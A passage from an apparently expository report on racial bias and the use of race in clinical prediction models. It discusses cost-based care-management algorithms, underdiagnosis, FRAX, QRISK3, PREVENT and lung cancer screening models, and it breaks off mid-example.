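Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. The larger increase in the paper's abstract, from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally ill. This increase shows the size of the disparity, but a working model could not reproduce it, because the swaps relied on illnesses that patients turned out to have, which a model can only predict.

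### Why accuracy checks missed it

The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both races. Among patients with a median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059. A developer who checked calibration separately by race would have found little wrong.

More accurate cost predictions would not have helped. Suppose patients in one group receive $800 of care for the same illnesses that are treated with $1,000 of care in another group. A perfect cost forecast would then give two patients the same score when the one from the first group has 25% more illness. Testing whether the score changed with a patient's recorded race would not have revealed the problem either, because race was not an input.

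The researchers found the fault only when they compared patients' scores with their health, which was not the target, and broke the results down by race. Ladin and colleagues warn that the usual performance measures cannot detect label bias. The GUIDE panel therefore tells developers to examine whether the outcome suits the decision and is equally informative across racial groups.

Doctors were supposed to provide another check on the algorithm, but at this hospital their knowledge of patients made little difference to the share of enrolled patients who were Black. PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* quotes a spokesman for Optum, the company behind the algorithm, who said that such tools should never replace a doctor's knowledge of individual patients. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with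 similar scores would have produced 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. Choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score would have produced 26.9%.

### What happened after the study

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. Black patients in its data had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then worked on a target that combined health with cost, leaving the rest of the algorithm unchanged. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758 illnesses. They planned further improvements for a later version.

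Keeping some cost in the target is defensible, since these programs aim partly to save money. They save it mainly by preventing medical crises, while spending more on primary care and help at home. The cost of emergency visits and hospital stays therefore fits that aim better than total cost does.

The fault extended beyond one company. In 2016, the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. Developers can now compare targets before building a full model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes AEquity, a method for doing this, which its developers tried on the same three targets using a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data. It is harder to establish how far the industry has moved since 2019, and Obermeyer was still discussing the issue in KFF's *Is AI (Still) Biased?*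 in June 2026.

### Recorded diagnoses

Replacing cost with diagnoses as the target outcome reduces the problem but does not remove it, because an illness enters the records only after somebody has looked for it. Unrecorded illnesses are hard to count, since doctors mostly test patients they already suspect are ill.

Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *The Label Is Not the Disease* by using data from UK Biobank, a British research project that took blood from every volunteer at enrollment. Among the 186,449 participants they studied, 19% of those with blood sugar in the diabetic range had no record of diabetes. Similarly, 32% of those with reduced kidney function and 62% of those with anemia had no record of the condition.

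The researchers then built models to choose which people without a diagnosis should have a blood test. Two versions used the same inputs, but one was trained to predict recorded diagnoses and the other to predict the blood results. The researchers assumed the health service could test the 10% of people with the highest scores. The version trained on diagnoses found 26% fewer people with diabetic blood sugar, 23% fewer with reduced kidney function and 29% fewer with anemia than the version trained on blood results.

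The diabetes model trained on diagnoses found 32% of non-white participants with undiagnosed diabetic blood sugar, while the model trained on blood results found 89%. Recall among white participants was the same for both models.

Most of the second model's gain came from testing far more non-white people. It selected 74% of non-white participants without a diagnosis for testing, compared with 26% for the first model. Selecting 74% of them at random would have found about 74% of the cases. With both models, only about 3% of the non-white people selected had diabetic blood sugar, hardly more than the 2.6% among all non-white participants without a diagnosis. Testing more non-white people may well be right, since undiagnosed diabetic blood sugar was nearly four times as common among them as among white participants (2.6% against 0.7%).

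Even the blood test may be a biased target. It measures HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over several months, and some studies have found higher HbA1c in Black and South Asian people than in white people with the same blood sugar. If these findings are right, part of the racial gap in test results does not reflect a difference in diabetes rates.

Medical records sometimes miss less illness in disadvantaged groups than in others. Among people with undiagnosed anemia at enrollment, doctors recorded it within five years for 44% of non-white participants and 30% of white participants. People in the most deprived areas also got a diagnosis sooner than those in the least deprived areas. The severity of the anemia did not explain either difference. A developer who assumes that minority patients are always underdiagnosed could therefore correct a model in the wrong direction.

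Later diagnoses are a poor test of such a model. Of the anemia models that Jeong and colleagues built with their main machine-learning method, the one that best predicted later diagnoses was the worst at finding people who already had anemia. A team that validated the models against later diagnoses would have chosen that one.

Few health systems can test everyone's blood, so some researchers try to correct the records instead. *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues, May 2026) proposes a method for diseases that get steadily worse. If doctors tend to catch a disease late in one group and early in another, they are probably testing the first group less. The method uses the timing of tests and the stage at diagnosis to estimate how often each group gets tested and how fast the disease progresses. It then estimates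 who would have been diagnosed if doctors had tested everyone as often as a well-monitored reference group, and fills in the missing cases before training the model.

The researchers first tested the correction on simulated patients, whose true disease status was known. In the underdiagnosed group, an ordinary model predicted too few cases, with 1.34 actual cases for each one predicted. Leaving group membership out of the model lowered this ratio only slightly, to 1.30. The correction lowered it to 1.01, but only to 1.20 when the diagnostic test sometimes missed the disease.

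They then applied it to chronic kidney disease in 123,460 UK Biobank participants. Diabetes affected testing most, raising the odds of a urine test in any six months about tenfold. Non-White patients were tested somewhat more than White ones, and women less than men. Among patients without diabetes, the correction improved the ratio of observed to predicted cases from 1.55 to 1.01. Dropping ethnicity, sex and deprivation from the inputs left the ratio at 1.55. These figures are weaker evidence than the simulation, because the "observed" cases included the ones the method had filled in. They show that the new model matches the corrected records, but a blood or urine survey would be needed to show that those records match who actually has the disease.

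### When adding race deepens the error

An extra input usually makes a model better at predicting its target, but if the target is biased, the input can make the model worse at predicting the outcome that matters. Manski argues for using every predictor, but he rules out this problem by assuming that the doctor knows the true probability of the outcome. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) work out what happens without that assumption in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*.

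Let *Y* be the true outcome, *Y*′ the recorded one, *X* the existing inputs and *Z* an extra input such as race. Let *f* be the best prediction of *Y*′ from *X* and *Z*. Their theorem implies that adding *Z* changes the average squared error in predicting *Y* by

E[Var(*f* | *X*)] − 2 × E[Cov(*f*, *Y* | *X*)].

The first term is the amount by which predictions now differ among patients who looked identical before. It can't be negative, so it always adds to the error. The second term is positive if the new differences in prediction run in the same direction as the true differences between patients, and it can offset the first term only if it is positive.

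The result is simpler with two racial groups. Let *d*′ be the recorded gap between otherwise similar members of the two groups, and *d* the true gap, measured on the same scale. Adding race changes the error in proportion to *d*′(*d*′ − 2*d*), so it reduces the error only if the true gap runs in the same direction as the recorded gap and is more than half as large.

The care-management algorithm does not meet this condition. Care for Black patients cost less than care for White patients with the same illnesses, and there is no reason to think they needed less of it. Adding race would have improved the cost forecasts by lowering Black patients' scores, but it would also have moved them further down a list on which they already ranked too low.

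A biased target doesn't always make using race harmful. Suppose two groups of equal size have true diabetes risks of 8% and 12%. Doctors diagnose every case in the first group but miss some in the second.

| Cases missed in the second group | Recorded risks | Estimate without race | Estimates with race | Error for the second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 8% and 9% | 8.5% for everyone | 8% and 9% | 3.5 points too low without race, 3 with it |
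| Half | 8% and 6% | 7% for everyone | 8% and 6% | 5 points too low without race, 6 with it |

If doctors miss a quarter of the cases, the higher-risk group still appears to be at higher risk in the records, and using race improves the estimates for both groups. If they miss half, that group appears to be at lower risk than the other, and a model that uses race will wrongly predict the same. In both cases, most of the error remains whether or not the model uses race.

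Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also tested the idea on a synthetic dataset released by Obermeyer's team. They trained two models to predict cost. One used all 150 available inputs, and the other used only the 128 about current health, leaving out past costs and demographic facts, including race. At every program size they tried, the smaller model selected more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year. It also selected more Black patients. Because the researchers removed past costs and demographics together, the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from removing race.

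In the bowel cancer study by Zink and colleagues, the unreliable record was an input, family history, and race helped the model give it less weight. But when the target is unreliable, the model has no better record of the outcome to learn from.

### Race without a race field

Removing the race field from a dataset may not remove all information about race. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, note that a person's address often makes race easy to predict. Ladin and colleagues warn that machine-learning models with many inputs can reconstruct race without anyone intending it.

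In 2022, a team led by the radiologist Judy Gichoya showed that neural networks could identify patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays with high accuracy, which radiologists can't do. The same year, a team led by Hammaad Adam found that models could identify race from clinical notes even after the researchers had removed every explicit mention of it, although human experts given the same notes could not.

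Image models with no race input behave differently across racial groups, although a model that could recover race does not necessarily use it. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) tested 117 models for detecting problems such as pneumonia in chest X-rays, using images from two hospitals that had recorded race. Within each hospital, the models ranked X-rays with a problem above those without one about equally well in every racial group. However, when one threshold applied to everyone, false alarm rates differed between groups. In one hospital, this gap was statistically significant for 107 of the models, with a median of 12 extra false alarms per 100 healthy X-rays. In the other, it was significant for 54, with a median of 6.

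These gaps show that a model without a race field can still treat groups differently. They do not prove that the models detected race, since groups of patients can also differ in age, in how ill they are and in how staff took the X-rays. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining the threshold for each group before retraining a model. A hospital that then set separate thresholds would have to use race in the decision, which anticlassification forbids.

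When a model's target is biased, race inferred from other inputs is as dangerous as recorded race. A cost model that can infer race from addresses or notes can use it to give Black patients lower scores, and nobody reading the list of inputs would know. Where the target is sound and the use is non-polar, the same inference might improve a patient's estimate.

### Neighborhood deprivation in place of race

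If race stands in for social conditions, measuring those conditions instead seems an obvious improvement. The race-free PREVENT equations for heart disease and stroke, which the American Heart Association published in 2023, partly do this. They replaced a calculator that had separate equations for Black and White patients, and their inputs include age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol, kidney function, diabetes and smoking. A doctor can also enter the patient's ZIP code, which PREVENT converts into a deprivation index based on census figures for conditions such as poverty, schooling, crowded housing and car ownership.

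The index has advantages over race. It can raise the estimate for a White patient in a poor area, which a race term never does, and it points toward causes that a government could change. But it describes the area where a patient lives, and she may be very different from her neighbors.

Suppose that poor people have a 12% risk of heart disease and everyone else 6%, whatever their race. Half the residents of one ZIP code are poor, so a model that uses only the ZIP code predicts a 9% risk for all of them. Suppose also that half the residents are Black and half White, and that 80% of the Black residents are poor but only 20% of the White ones. The average risk is 10.8% for Black residents and 7.2% for White residents. The model therefore underestimates the average risk for Black residents by 1.8 percentage points and overestimates it for White residents by the same amount, even though race has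 no effect on risk once a person's own poverty is known. A better index of the area would not remove this error, but asking patients about their income would.

Crude measures of income did not fully replace race in the models of diabetes, heart surgery and dialysis deaths discussed earlier. Either these measures miss too much about patients' circumstances, or race also stands in for something else, such as how clinicians treat them.

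PREVENT's developers found that the deprivation index and two laboratory tests together improved the ranking of patients by only about half a percentage point. The index could still be useful, because a new input can change which patients cross a threshold while barely changing the overall ranking, as race did in the bowel cancer study. A better test would compare predicted and observed risk by race within areas of similar deprivation, near the risk level at which doctors recommend a statin.

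Where neighborhoods are segregated, the index is also partly a proxy for race, so a strict believer in anticlassification has reason to reject it too. Patients may not prefer it either, since fewer of those surveyed were comfortable with the use of postal codes than with the use of race. The index also doesn't correct a biased target. If people in poor areas get less care for the same illness, including the index in a model that predicts cost will lower their scores.

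The index measures characteristics of areas, which is what a health department needs to know when deciding where to open a clinic. It is less suited to a patient deciding about a statin, because she needs information about herself.

### A test for any target

Before choosing the inputs, a developer can ask whether a model that predicted the target perfectly would meet the stated purpose for every group. Assuming perfect accuracy rules out the algorithm and a shortage of data as explanations for poor results.

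| Purpose | Target | What a perfect prediction would provide | Would it meet the purpose for every group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give extra help to the sickest patients | Next year's cost of care | A list of the most expensive patients | No. Groups that get less care for the same illness would rank too low |
| Find people with undiagnosed diabetes | A recorded diagnosis | A list of people whom doctors will diagnose | No. It would leave out the people whom doctors overlook |
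| Find people with undiagnosed diabetes | HbA1c measured in everyone | A list of people with results in the diabetic range | Nearly, unless HbA1c differs between groups with the same blood sugar |
| Decide who should start a statin | Heart attacks under usual care | Each patient's risk, given the treatment that similar patients got | No, if some groups were already getting more statins |

Answering the question requires knowing how each outcome gets into the records, which accuracy scores don't show. If the true outcome is missing, a team can collect it for some patients. Jeong and colleagues used blood results from a random 10% of the people in their training data, and found that training on those results alone did at least as well as using them to correct a model built on diagnoses. If the team can't collect the true outcome for any patients, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest simulating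 it under a range of plausible assumptions and checking whether the choice of inputs changes.

The answer also depends on the exact wording of the purpose. A perfect forecast of illness would find the sickest patients in every group, which was the care-management program's stated purpose. If the purpose were to prevent as many hospital stays as possible, the same forecast could fail, because the sickest patients are not always those a nurse could help keep out of the hospital. The team would then need to predict how much the program would help each patient avoid a hospital stay.

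## Defining the target population

A model can predict the right outcome accurately at one hospital and still mislead doctors at another. Transportability is whether a model that works in one population also works in another. To assess it, a team first has to define the target population.

A complete definition of the target population covers the place, period, care setting, eligibility criteria and point in care when the model is used. For QRISK3, the British heart-risk calculator, the target population could be people in England today who attend a general practice, are aged 25 to 84, have no heart disease, take no statin and are at the visit where they discuss prevention.

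The training sample differs from the target population. Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle built QRISK3 on 7.9 million patients registered with English practices between 1998 and 2015 (*Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms to estimate future risk*, 2017). They excluded about 31,000 people who had no deprivation score, which is based on postcode. People without a score have usually moved into newly built housing or have no permanent home, so homeless patients are in the target population but missing from the training sample. The patients who get scored are a third group, because some eligible people never see a doctor and some clinicians use the calculator on people outside the target population.

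### Why a race term can fail in a new place

In this invented example, two hospitals use a model that predicts an illness. Neither hospital records whether patients are insured. The risk is 5% for insured patients and 15% for uninsured patients, whatever their race.

| | Black patients uninsured | White patients uninsured | Black patients' risk | White patients' risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 60% | 20% | 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 5% = 11% | 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 5% = 7% |
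| Second hospital | 20% | 20% | 7% | 7% |

A race-aware model trained at the first hospital correctly learns that Black patients have a risk 4 points higher. At the second hospital, it overstates their risk by 4 points. In general,

P(illness | race) = Σ P(illness | race, insurance) × P(insurance | race)

The first factor is the same at both hospitals, but the second is not, and a race term absorbs both.

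Leaving race out doesn't make the model transportable. If each hospital has equal numbers of Black and White patients, a race-unaware model from the first hospital estimates everyone's risk at 9%, which is 2 points too high for both groups at the second. Adjusting the race-aware model to the second hospital's overall rate doesn't work either. Subtracting 2 points from every estimate corrects the average to 7%, but it gives Black patients 9% and White patients 5% when both groups' risk is 7%. Recording insurance would solve the problem, because the risks of 5% and 15% hold at both hospitals.

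Populations can also differ in ways unrelated to race. The kidney failure risk equation estimates a patient's chance of kidney failure without using race. *Using the kidney failure risk equation to predict end-stage kidney disease* found that the equation overestimated risk for White patients with chronic kidney disease. *Investigation of end-stage kidney disease risk prediction in an ethnically diverse cohort* found that it underestimated risk for both White and African Caribbean patients with type 2 diabetes.

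### FRAX and its country versions

FRAX estimates a person's chance of a major fracture (hip, spine, upper arm or wrist) within ten years, and of a hip fracture alone. Doctors use it to help decide who should take bone-protecting drugs. Hip fracture rates vary more than tenfold around the world, so each country's version uses that country's fracture rates. It also uses the country's death rates, because people who die earlier have less time in which to have a fracture.

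Many countries lack fracture data. *A surrogate FRAX model for Nepal* (Johansson, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) combines Nepal's death rates with the fracture rates of people of Indian ethnicity in Singapore. Using fracture rates from mainland China instead lowered the estimates by 20% to 25%. Twelve earlier country versions of FRAX also borrow fracture rates. Armenia's version once used Romanian rates, and its estimates changed substantially when local data replaced them.

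How much the target population matters depends on the model's purpose. The Nepalese and Singaporean versions rank people in almost exactly the same order, so either could be used to offer treatment to a fixed number of the highest-risk patients. But if treatment were offered to everyone above a fixed risk threshold, the two versions would select different numbers of people. An error in a race term harms the ranking more, because it moves one group relative to another.

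The United States has had four versions of the FRAX fracture risk calculator since 2008, for White, Black, Asian and Hispanic people. In *Race-specific FRAX models are evidence-based and support equitable care*, Kanis, Harvey and colleagues (2024) report that the calculator gives a Black woman 0.43 times the fracture risk of a White woman with the same answers, an Asian woman 0.50 times and a Hispanic woman 0.53 times. For example, a 65-year-old woman whose bone density is at the usual cutoff for osteoporosis has an estimated risk of 18% if White and 7.5% if Black.

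Kanis and colleagues want to keep these versions but say the ratios probably don't apply outside the United States. Several of them work at the Sheffield center that launched FRAX. Black Americans have a much higher fracture risk than Black populations in Africa. Immigrants to Sweden break their hips far less often than people born there, and their rate rises only slightly the longer they live there. The factor of 0.43 therefore compares two groups of American women and does not describe Black women everywhere.

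FRAX's factors may not be quite right in the United States either. *Racial and ethnic difference in the risk of fractures* pooled American studies and found that, compared with White people, fracture risk was 54% lower in Black people, 45% lower in Asian Americans, 34% lower in Hispanic people and 20% lower in American Indians. FRAX's factors imply reductions of 57% for Black people, 50% for Asian Americans and 47% for Hispanic people. The Hispanic adjustment looks too large, although the pooled figure for that group showed signs of publication bias, and FRAX also takes deaths into account. FRAX has no separate version for American Indians or people of mixed race.

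### The task force's advice

*The American Society for Bone and Mineral Research Task Force* (2024) recommends replacing the four American versions of FRAX with a single calculator that reflects the country's demographics and leaves out race. Its review found six eligible studies of how well FRAX predicted fractures, all from two groups of women, one more than 80% White and the other more than 99%. The studies included too few fractures among Black and Hispanic women for stable estimates. Until a new calculator exists, the task force suggests giving Asian, Black and Hispanic patients a range of fracture risk instead of a single figure.

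ASBMR's *Task Force Report Identifies Lack of Diversity in Research Data* (2024) adds that doctors should consider telling these patients that their risk may be higher than the calculator shows. The evidence for that warning is weak. In *Performance of FRAX in Predicting Fractures in US Postmenopausal Women*, Wu, Xiao and Xu (2020) found that FRAX predicted too many fractures in one of the two groups. The excess was largest among women with low genetic risk, especially Asian women, for whom it predicted 3.5 times as many fractures as occurred.

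The shortage of data is a better argument for reporting a range than for using a single national calculator, which also makes an assumption, that Black women's risk equals the national average. Suppose the estimates of 18% for White women and 7.5% for Black women are right, and a new calculator reflects a population that is 80% White and 20% Black. It would give all these women a risk of 15.9%, about twice the true figure for Black women. In a clinic whose patients are 80% Black and 20% White, the true average risk would be 9.6%, so the calculator's estimates would also be far too high on average.

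ReachMD's *Evaluating the Impact of a Race-Neutral US FRAX Model* (2025) describes an analysis of national survey data in which removing race raised the share of Black women who qualified for treatment from 1.9% to 5.2% and lowered the share of White women from 18.4% to 14.9%. Kanis and colleagues expect the extra treatment to expose women to side effects for little benefit. ASBMR points out that Black women are more likely to die or become disabled after a hip fracture, and that doctors refer them for bone scans less often. Their worse outcomes could justify treating Black women at a lower fracture risk, and the lower referral rate is a reason for more scans, but neither shows that their estimated risk should be higher. As of May 2026, FRAX still used race, according to Adibi and Sadatsafavi.

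### Ethnicity in QRISK3

QRISK3 uses nine ethnic categories. The table shows how often some of these groups develop heart disease or stroke compared with otherwise similar patients in the "White or not recorded" category.

| Recorded ethnicity | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistani | 1.76 | 1.61 |
| Bangladeshi | 1.34 | 1.70 |
| Indian | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| Black Caribbean | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Black African | 0.68 | 0.67 |
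| Chinese | 0.72 | 0.66 |

An American form would usually put Bangladeshi and Chinese men in one "Asian" category, although in England the rate for Bangladeshi men is about 2.6 times the rate for Chinese men. *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* shows that this category combines groups that differ in the United States too. The calibration slope of these race-free heart equations, ideally 1, was 0.84 for Asian patients as a whole, but 0.99 for Asian Indian patients and 0.73 for Chinese patients, whose risk the equations overestimated most.

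Being Black lowers the estimate in QRISK3 but raised it in the American study of people who use cocaine or methamphetamine. The comparison is rough because the two models cover different patients and use different inputs. Still, a developer who used either model's race term in the other country could adjust estimates in the wrong direction.

*Risks of cardio-vascular diseases among highly active antiretroviral therapy (HAART) treated HIV* used QRISK3 for Nigerian patients with HIV in Lagos, on the grounds that it "was adjusted for ethnicity" and so suited Black Africans. But QRISK3's "Black African" term compares Black African patients in England with other patients there, and contains no information about rates of heart disease in Lagos. The Lagos patients also differed from the training sample in care setting and health. QRISK3's developers had tested HIV as an input and left it out because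 its association with heart disease was not statistically significant.

The "White or not recorded" category can distort risk estimates even in England. Practices had recorded ethnicity for only 65% of the women and 60% of the men in the training sample, so roughly two-fifths of the people in this category had no recorded ethnicity. A Bangladeshi man whose estimated risk would be 15% with his ethnicity recorded would get an estimate of about 9% without it, just below the 10% that British guidelines treat as high risk. *Survival Benefits of Statins for Primary Prevention* had to treat every patient as White when it applied an earlier version of QRISK, because its database didn't include ethnicity. It acknowledged that this would underestimate risk for South Asian patients and overestimate it for Black Caribbean patients, among others.

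### Categories that change and records that disagree

In March 2024, as Were and colleagues note, the US government added "Middle Eastern or North African" to its standard racial categories. The earlier standard counted people in this group as White. A race-aware model trained on older records has no weight for the new category, so its developer must keep treating these patients as White or collect enough new data to estimate a weight.

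Hospitals also differ in how they record race. *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data* (Tsalidis, Bharadwaj and Shen, 2025) describes a project that combines intensive-care records from several hospitals. Some of the hospitals offer more than 100 ethnic subcategories. Some have patients of mixed background choose "multiracial," while others let them tick every category that applies. A model could therefore receive different inputs for the same patient at different hospitals.

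Studies that Tsalidis and colleagues cite found high rates of disagreement and missing data:

- At two New York clinics, 33% and 22% of patients described their race or ethnicity differently from the clinic's records.
- In a New York health system with 2.5 million patients, 57.9% had no race or ethnicity on file. Among patients there who entered their own, 66.5% chose something different from their record.
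- When researchers compared the records of patients admitted to two different hospitals, the hospitals usually agreed on who was White or Black but often disagreed about everyone else.

A patient's recorded race may differ from their self-reported race because they chose from a different list of categories, not because a clerk made a mistake. But some staff still guess a patient's race from their name or appearance. Many staff feel uncomfortable asking, and in one study 28% of respondents were uncomfortable telling a clerk their race.

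Errors in recording race weaken a model's race term and make it specific to the place where they occurred. Suppose the first hospital in the invented example has equal numbers of Black and White patients but records a quarter of each group as the other. The recorded risks become 10% for Black patients and 8% for White patients, and the gap shrinks from 4 percentage points to 2. At another hospital that has the same mix of patients but asks them their race, the model will underestimate Black patients' risk and overestimate White patients' risk, each by 1 point. Ladin and colleagues therefore want developers to report how they obtained data on race, and clinicians to define and record race in the same way when they use the model. They describe self-report as the usual gold standard.

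Patients who fit none of the categories get estimates that may not describe anyone. The 2012 lung reference had an "other" category for people of mixed or unlisted background, and their predictions were the average of those for the four listed groups. A woman with one Black and one White parent has to choose between two FRAX estimates, one more than twice the other. A doctor could show her both, much as the task force suggests giving a range. Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024) warn in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* that "other" and "mixed" categories can hide small groups, and that researchers sometimes remove people who don't fit the main categories. If a team removes these patients from its data, it can't check how well the model works for them.

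### Where the law restricts racial data

Some research can still distinguish between ethnic groups despite the French and Dutch bans on collecting racial data, as the Amsterdam study of heart risk did. But where hospitals don't record race, a model that uses race lacks one of its inputs, and a model that doesn't use it is hard to evaluate for each racial group. Medicare's decision to stop collecting race on its dialysis form creates a similar problem on a smaller scale.

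A developer in such a country can still match a model to national rates, as FRAX does. That corrects the average but could leave estimates too high for some groups and too low for others, as subtracting 2 points did in the invented example. A study of volunteers who give their ethnicity could reveal these errors without adding race to everyone's medical record, provided the volunteers resemble the patients who will be scored.

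### Checking a model in its target population

The main check is calibration within each group, using patients from the target population. Ladin and colleagues caution against judging a model by whether it catches the same share of cases in every group. They simulated 2 million patients in two groups, with average risks of 7.1% and 13.0%, and tested the formula that had generated the outcomes, so its predictions were as good as possible for both groups. Yet with a threshold of 10%, it flagged 42% of the people in the lower-risk group who had the outcome and 78% of those in the higher-risk group, because more people in the higher-risk group had risks above the threshold.

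A hospital can check a model's predictions less precisely in a group with few events. At the second hospital in the invented example, the race-aware model predicts 22 cases among 200 Black patients, but only 14 occur. With 14 cases, the margin of error runs from about 8 to 23, a range that includes the predicted 22, so the hospital can't rule out that the model is right. With 1,000 Black patients, the model predicts 110 cases and 70 occur. The margin now runs from about 55 to 88, so the model is clearly predicting too many cases. Leslie (2023), who compared the American FRAX versions to inform the task force, had data on 114,942 White women but only 485 Black women.

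The outcome must also be recorded in the same way as in the training data. Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and colleagues (2024), in *Development and validation of a new algorithm for improved cardiovascular risk prediction*, tested QRISK3 and a proposed successor, QR4, across the United Kingdom. For women, QRISK3's calibration slope was 1.00 in England, 1.50 in Scotland and 2.07 in Wales. The English data included hospital and death records, while the data from the other nations came only from family doctors and so missed some heart disease. The researchers attribute QR4's errors outside England to this gap, which probably affects QRISK3's results too. Family doctors in those nations had also recorded ethnicity for only 35.5% of patients, which makes it harder to check the models by ethnic group.

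If a model is poorly calibrated in a new population, the team can adjust it using local data but then needs to test the new version on other patients. *Cardiovascular disease risk prediction in multi-ethnic Asian populations* recalibrated American heart-risk equations for Singapore. The new version worked well for Chinese, Malay and Indian people in one study, but in a second study it still misjudged risk for Chinese men and women and for Malay women.

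When a group has too few events, the developer should say so next to the estimate, naming the group and the number of events. QRISK3's training data contained 417 cases of heart disease or stroke among Chinese patients, which is enough to estimate their overall rate to within about 10% but far too few to check the model separately for, say, Chinese women over 70 with diabetes. A doctor should treat the score as a rough guide for those patients.

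## From purpose and population to a decision about race

Once a hospital has checked a model on its own patients, it still has to decide whether to use a version with race. That decision depends on the answers to earlier questions, so it helps to take them in order:

1. What decision will the model inform, who makes it, and for which patients?
2. Would a perfect prediction of the target outcome serve that decision in every group?
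3. Do patients have reason to want a prediction in one direction, and is the action scarce?
4. Whose care changes if the model uses race, and are those patients better off?
5. If two goals still conflict, which comes first, and who chooses?
6. What reason will the hospital put on record?
7. What change in the model's use would reopen the question?

In *Development and preliminary testing of Health Equity Across the AI Lifecycle (HEAAL)*, Kim, Hasan and colleagues (2023) found that the order of steps mattered when they designed a longer procedure for American health systems. They grouped the first version by topic, such as fairness and fitness for purpose. Data scientists who tried it on a model of sepsis in children repeated some analyses and did others too early or too late. Kim and colleagues then rearranged the procedure to follow eight decisions that a health system makes when it adopts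 an AI tool. The result has 37 steps for a tool already in use and 34 for a new one. They had earlier interviewed 89 people, including 13 specialists in AI ethics and bias, and found no consensus on how to assess a tool's effect on health inequities. A procedure can show a hospital which part of its decision depends on that disagreement, though it can't settle the disagreement itself.

### Advising patients about lung cancer screening

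A yearly low-dose CT scan can find lung cancer while surgeons can still remove it. Since 2021, the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel whose advice determines much of what American insurers must cover, has recommended the scan for some people aged 50 to 80. They must have smoked the equivalent of a pack a day for 20 years and either still smoke or have quit within the past 15 years. Race is not one of the criteria, but Black Americans tend to develop lung cancer after less smoking than White Americans, so a fixed smoking cutoff leaves out a larger share of Black Americans at high risk. The task force lowered its cutoff from 30 years to 20 partly for this reason.

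Some health systems use a risk model instead. Tammemägi, Katki and colleagues (2013) published one called PLCOm2012 in *Selection Criteria for Lung-Cancer Screening*. It uses age, education, weight for height, lung disease, personal and family history of cancer, smoking, and race or ethnicity to estimate the chance of a lung cancer diagnosis within six years.

*Considerations for using predictive models that include race as an input variable* (2023) uses lung cancer screening as its example and addresses the people who install models in electronic records. They usually can't refit a model that someone else built, but they can enter each patient's recorded race, enter the same race for everyone, or choose another model. Entering "White" for everyone, as some clinicians did with the birth calculator, differs from using a model fitted without race, because the other weights are still the ones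 fitted with race in the model.

Suppose a health system wants to use PLCOm2012 to help doctors and patients decide about screening. It would use the model for patients aged 50 to 80 at its clinics who have ever smoked. The threshold is a six-year risk of 1.5%, and the system has enough scanners for everyone above it. The model was trained on a different group, mostly White volunteers who joined a cancer screening trial between 1993 and 2001.

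A diagnosis of lung cancer is a reasonably sound target outcome for this purpose. Untreated lung cancer usually causes symptoms that bring people to a doctor, so the records probably miss fewer cases than they do for diabetes. But even a model that predicted diagnoses perfectly would identify some patients who are too frail for surgery and have little to gain from an early finding, so the doctor has to consider separately whether a patient would benefit.

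This use of PLCOm2012 is non-polar because an underestimate can mean a late diagnosis, and an overestimate can lead to false alarms and risky biopsies. A broad label for the tool wouldn't have been enough to establish this. AFT's *Addressing Bias in Clinical Algorithms to Advance Health Equity* sorts clinical algorithms into four kinds by purpose: prompting clinicians to act, screening for high risk or early disease, allocating resources, and evaluating how well the body functions. PLCOm2012 is used for screening here, but it would fall under resource allocation if scans were scarce.

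The next step is to find out whose care depends on race. The table uses the model's published weights.

| Recorded race or ethnicity | Odds of lung cancer, compared with a White patient who gives the same answers | Estimate for that White patient when this patient reaches 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.48 times | 1.0% |
| White | 1 | 1.5% |
| Asian | 0.63 times | 2.4% |
| Hispanic | 0.48 times | 3.1% |

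If the health system entered "White" for everyone, Black patients whose estimates then fell between 1.0% and 1.5% would lose their recommendation for a scan, and some Asian and Hispanic patients would gain one. Removing race would therefore have opposite effects on different minority groups, and a hospital could miss both if it looked only at minority patients as a whole.

To tell whether those patients would be better off, the health system has to know their true risk. A threshold of 1.5% implies that scanning one person who will develop cancer justifies scanning about 66 who won't (0.985 / 0.015). Suppose using race adds 150 Black patients to those advised to have a scan. If their true risk averages 1.8%, about 2.7 of them will develop cancer, which justifies scanning about 177 people who won't. Only about 147 of the added patients won't develop cancer, so using race helps. If their true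 risk averages 1.2%, about 1.8 will develop cancer, which justifies scanning about 118 people who won't. About 148 of the added patients won't develop cancer, so using race does harm.

No single health system could tell 2.7 expected cancers from 1.8 by counting cases in this group. It would need pooled data from many systems, and even those might include too few Hispanic patients, who made up a small share of the original trial. For them, a doctor could show the estimates with and without the ethnicity term. If pooled data confirm that Black patients have a higher risk, the health system has good reason to keep the term for them. The stakes are modest overall. Coots and colleagues found that lung cancer estimates with and without race led to the same decision for 95% of people.

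### When scans run short

Suppose the health system loses half its scanners and has to rank patients. The use is now polar because patients with higher scores get the scans, so the health system has to go back to the first question. It could aim to find the most cancers or to save the most years of life.

In this invented example, two groups of patients have identical records except for race. Screening prevents death in 15% of the people who would otherwise develop lung cancer. Black patients have a slightly higher risk of lung cancer but live fewer years after a cure because of other illnesses.

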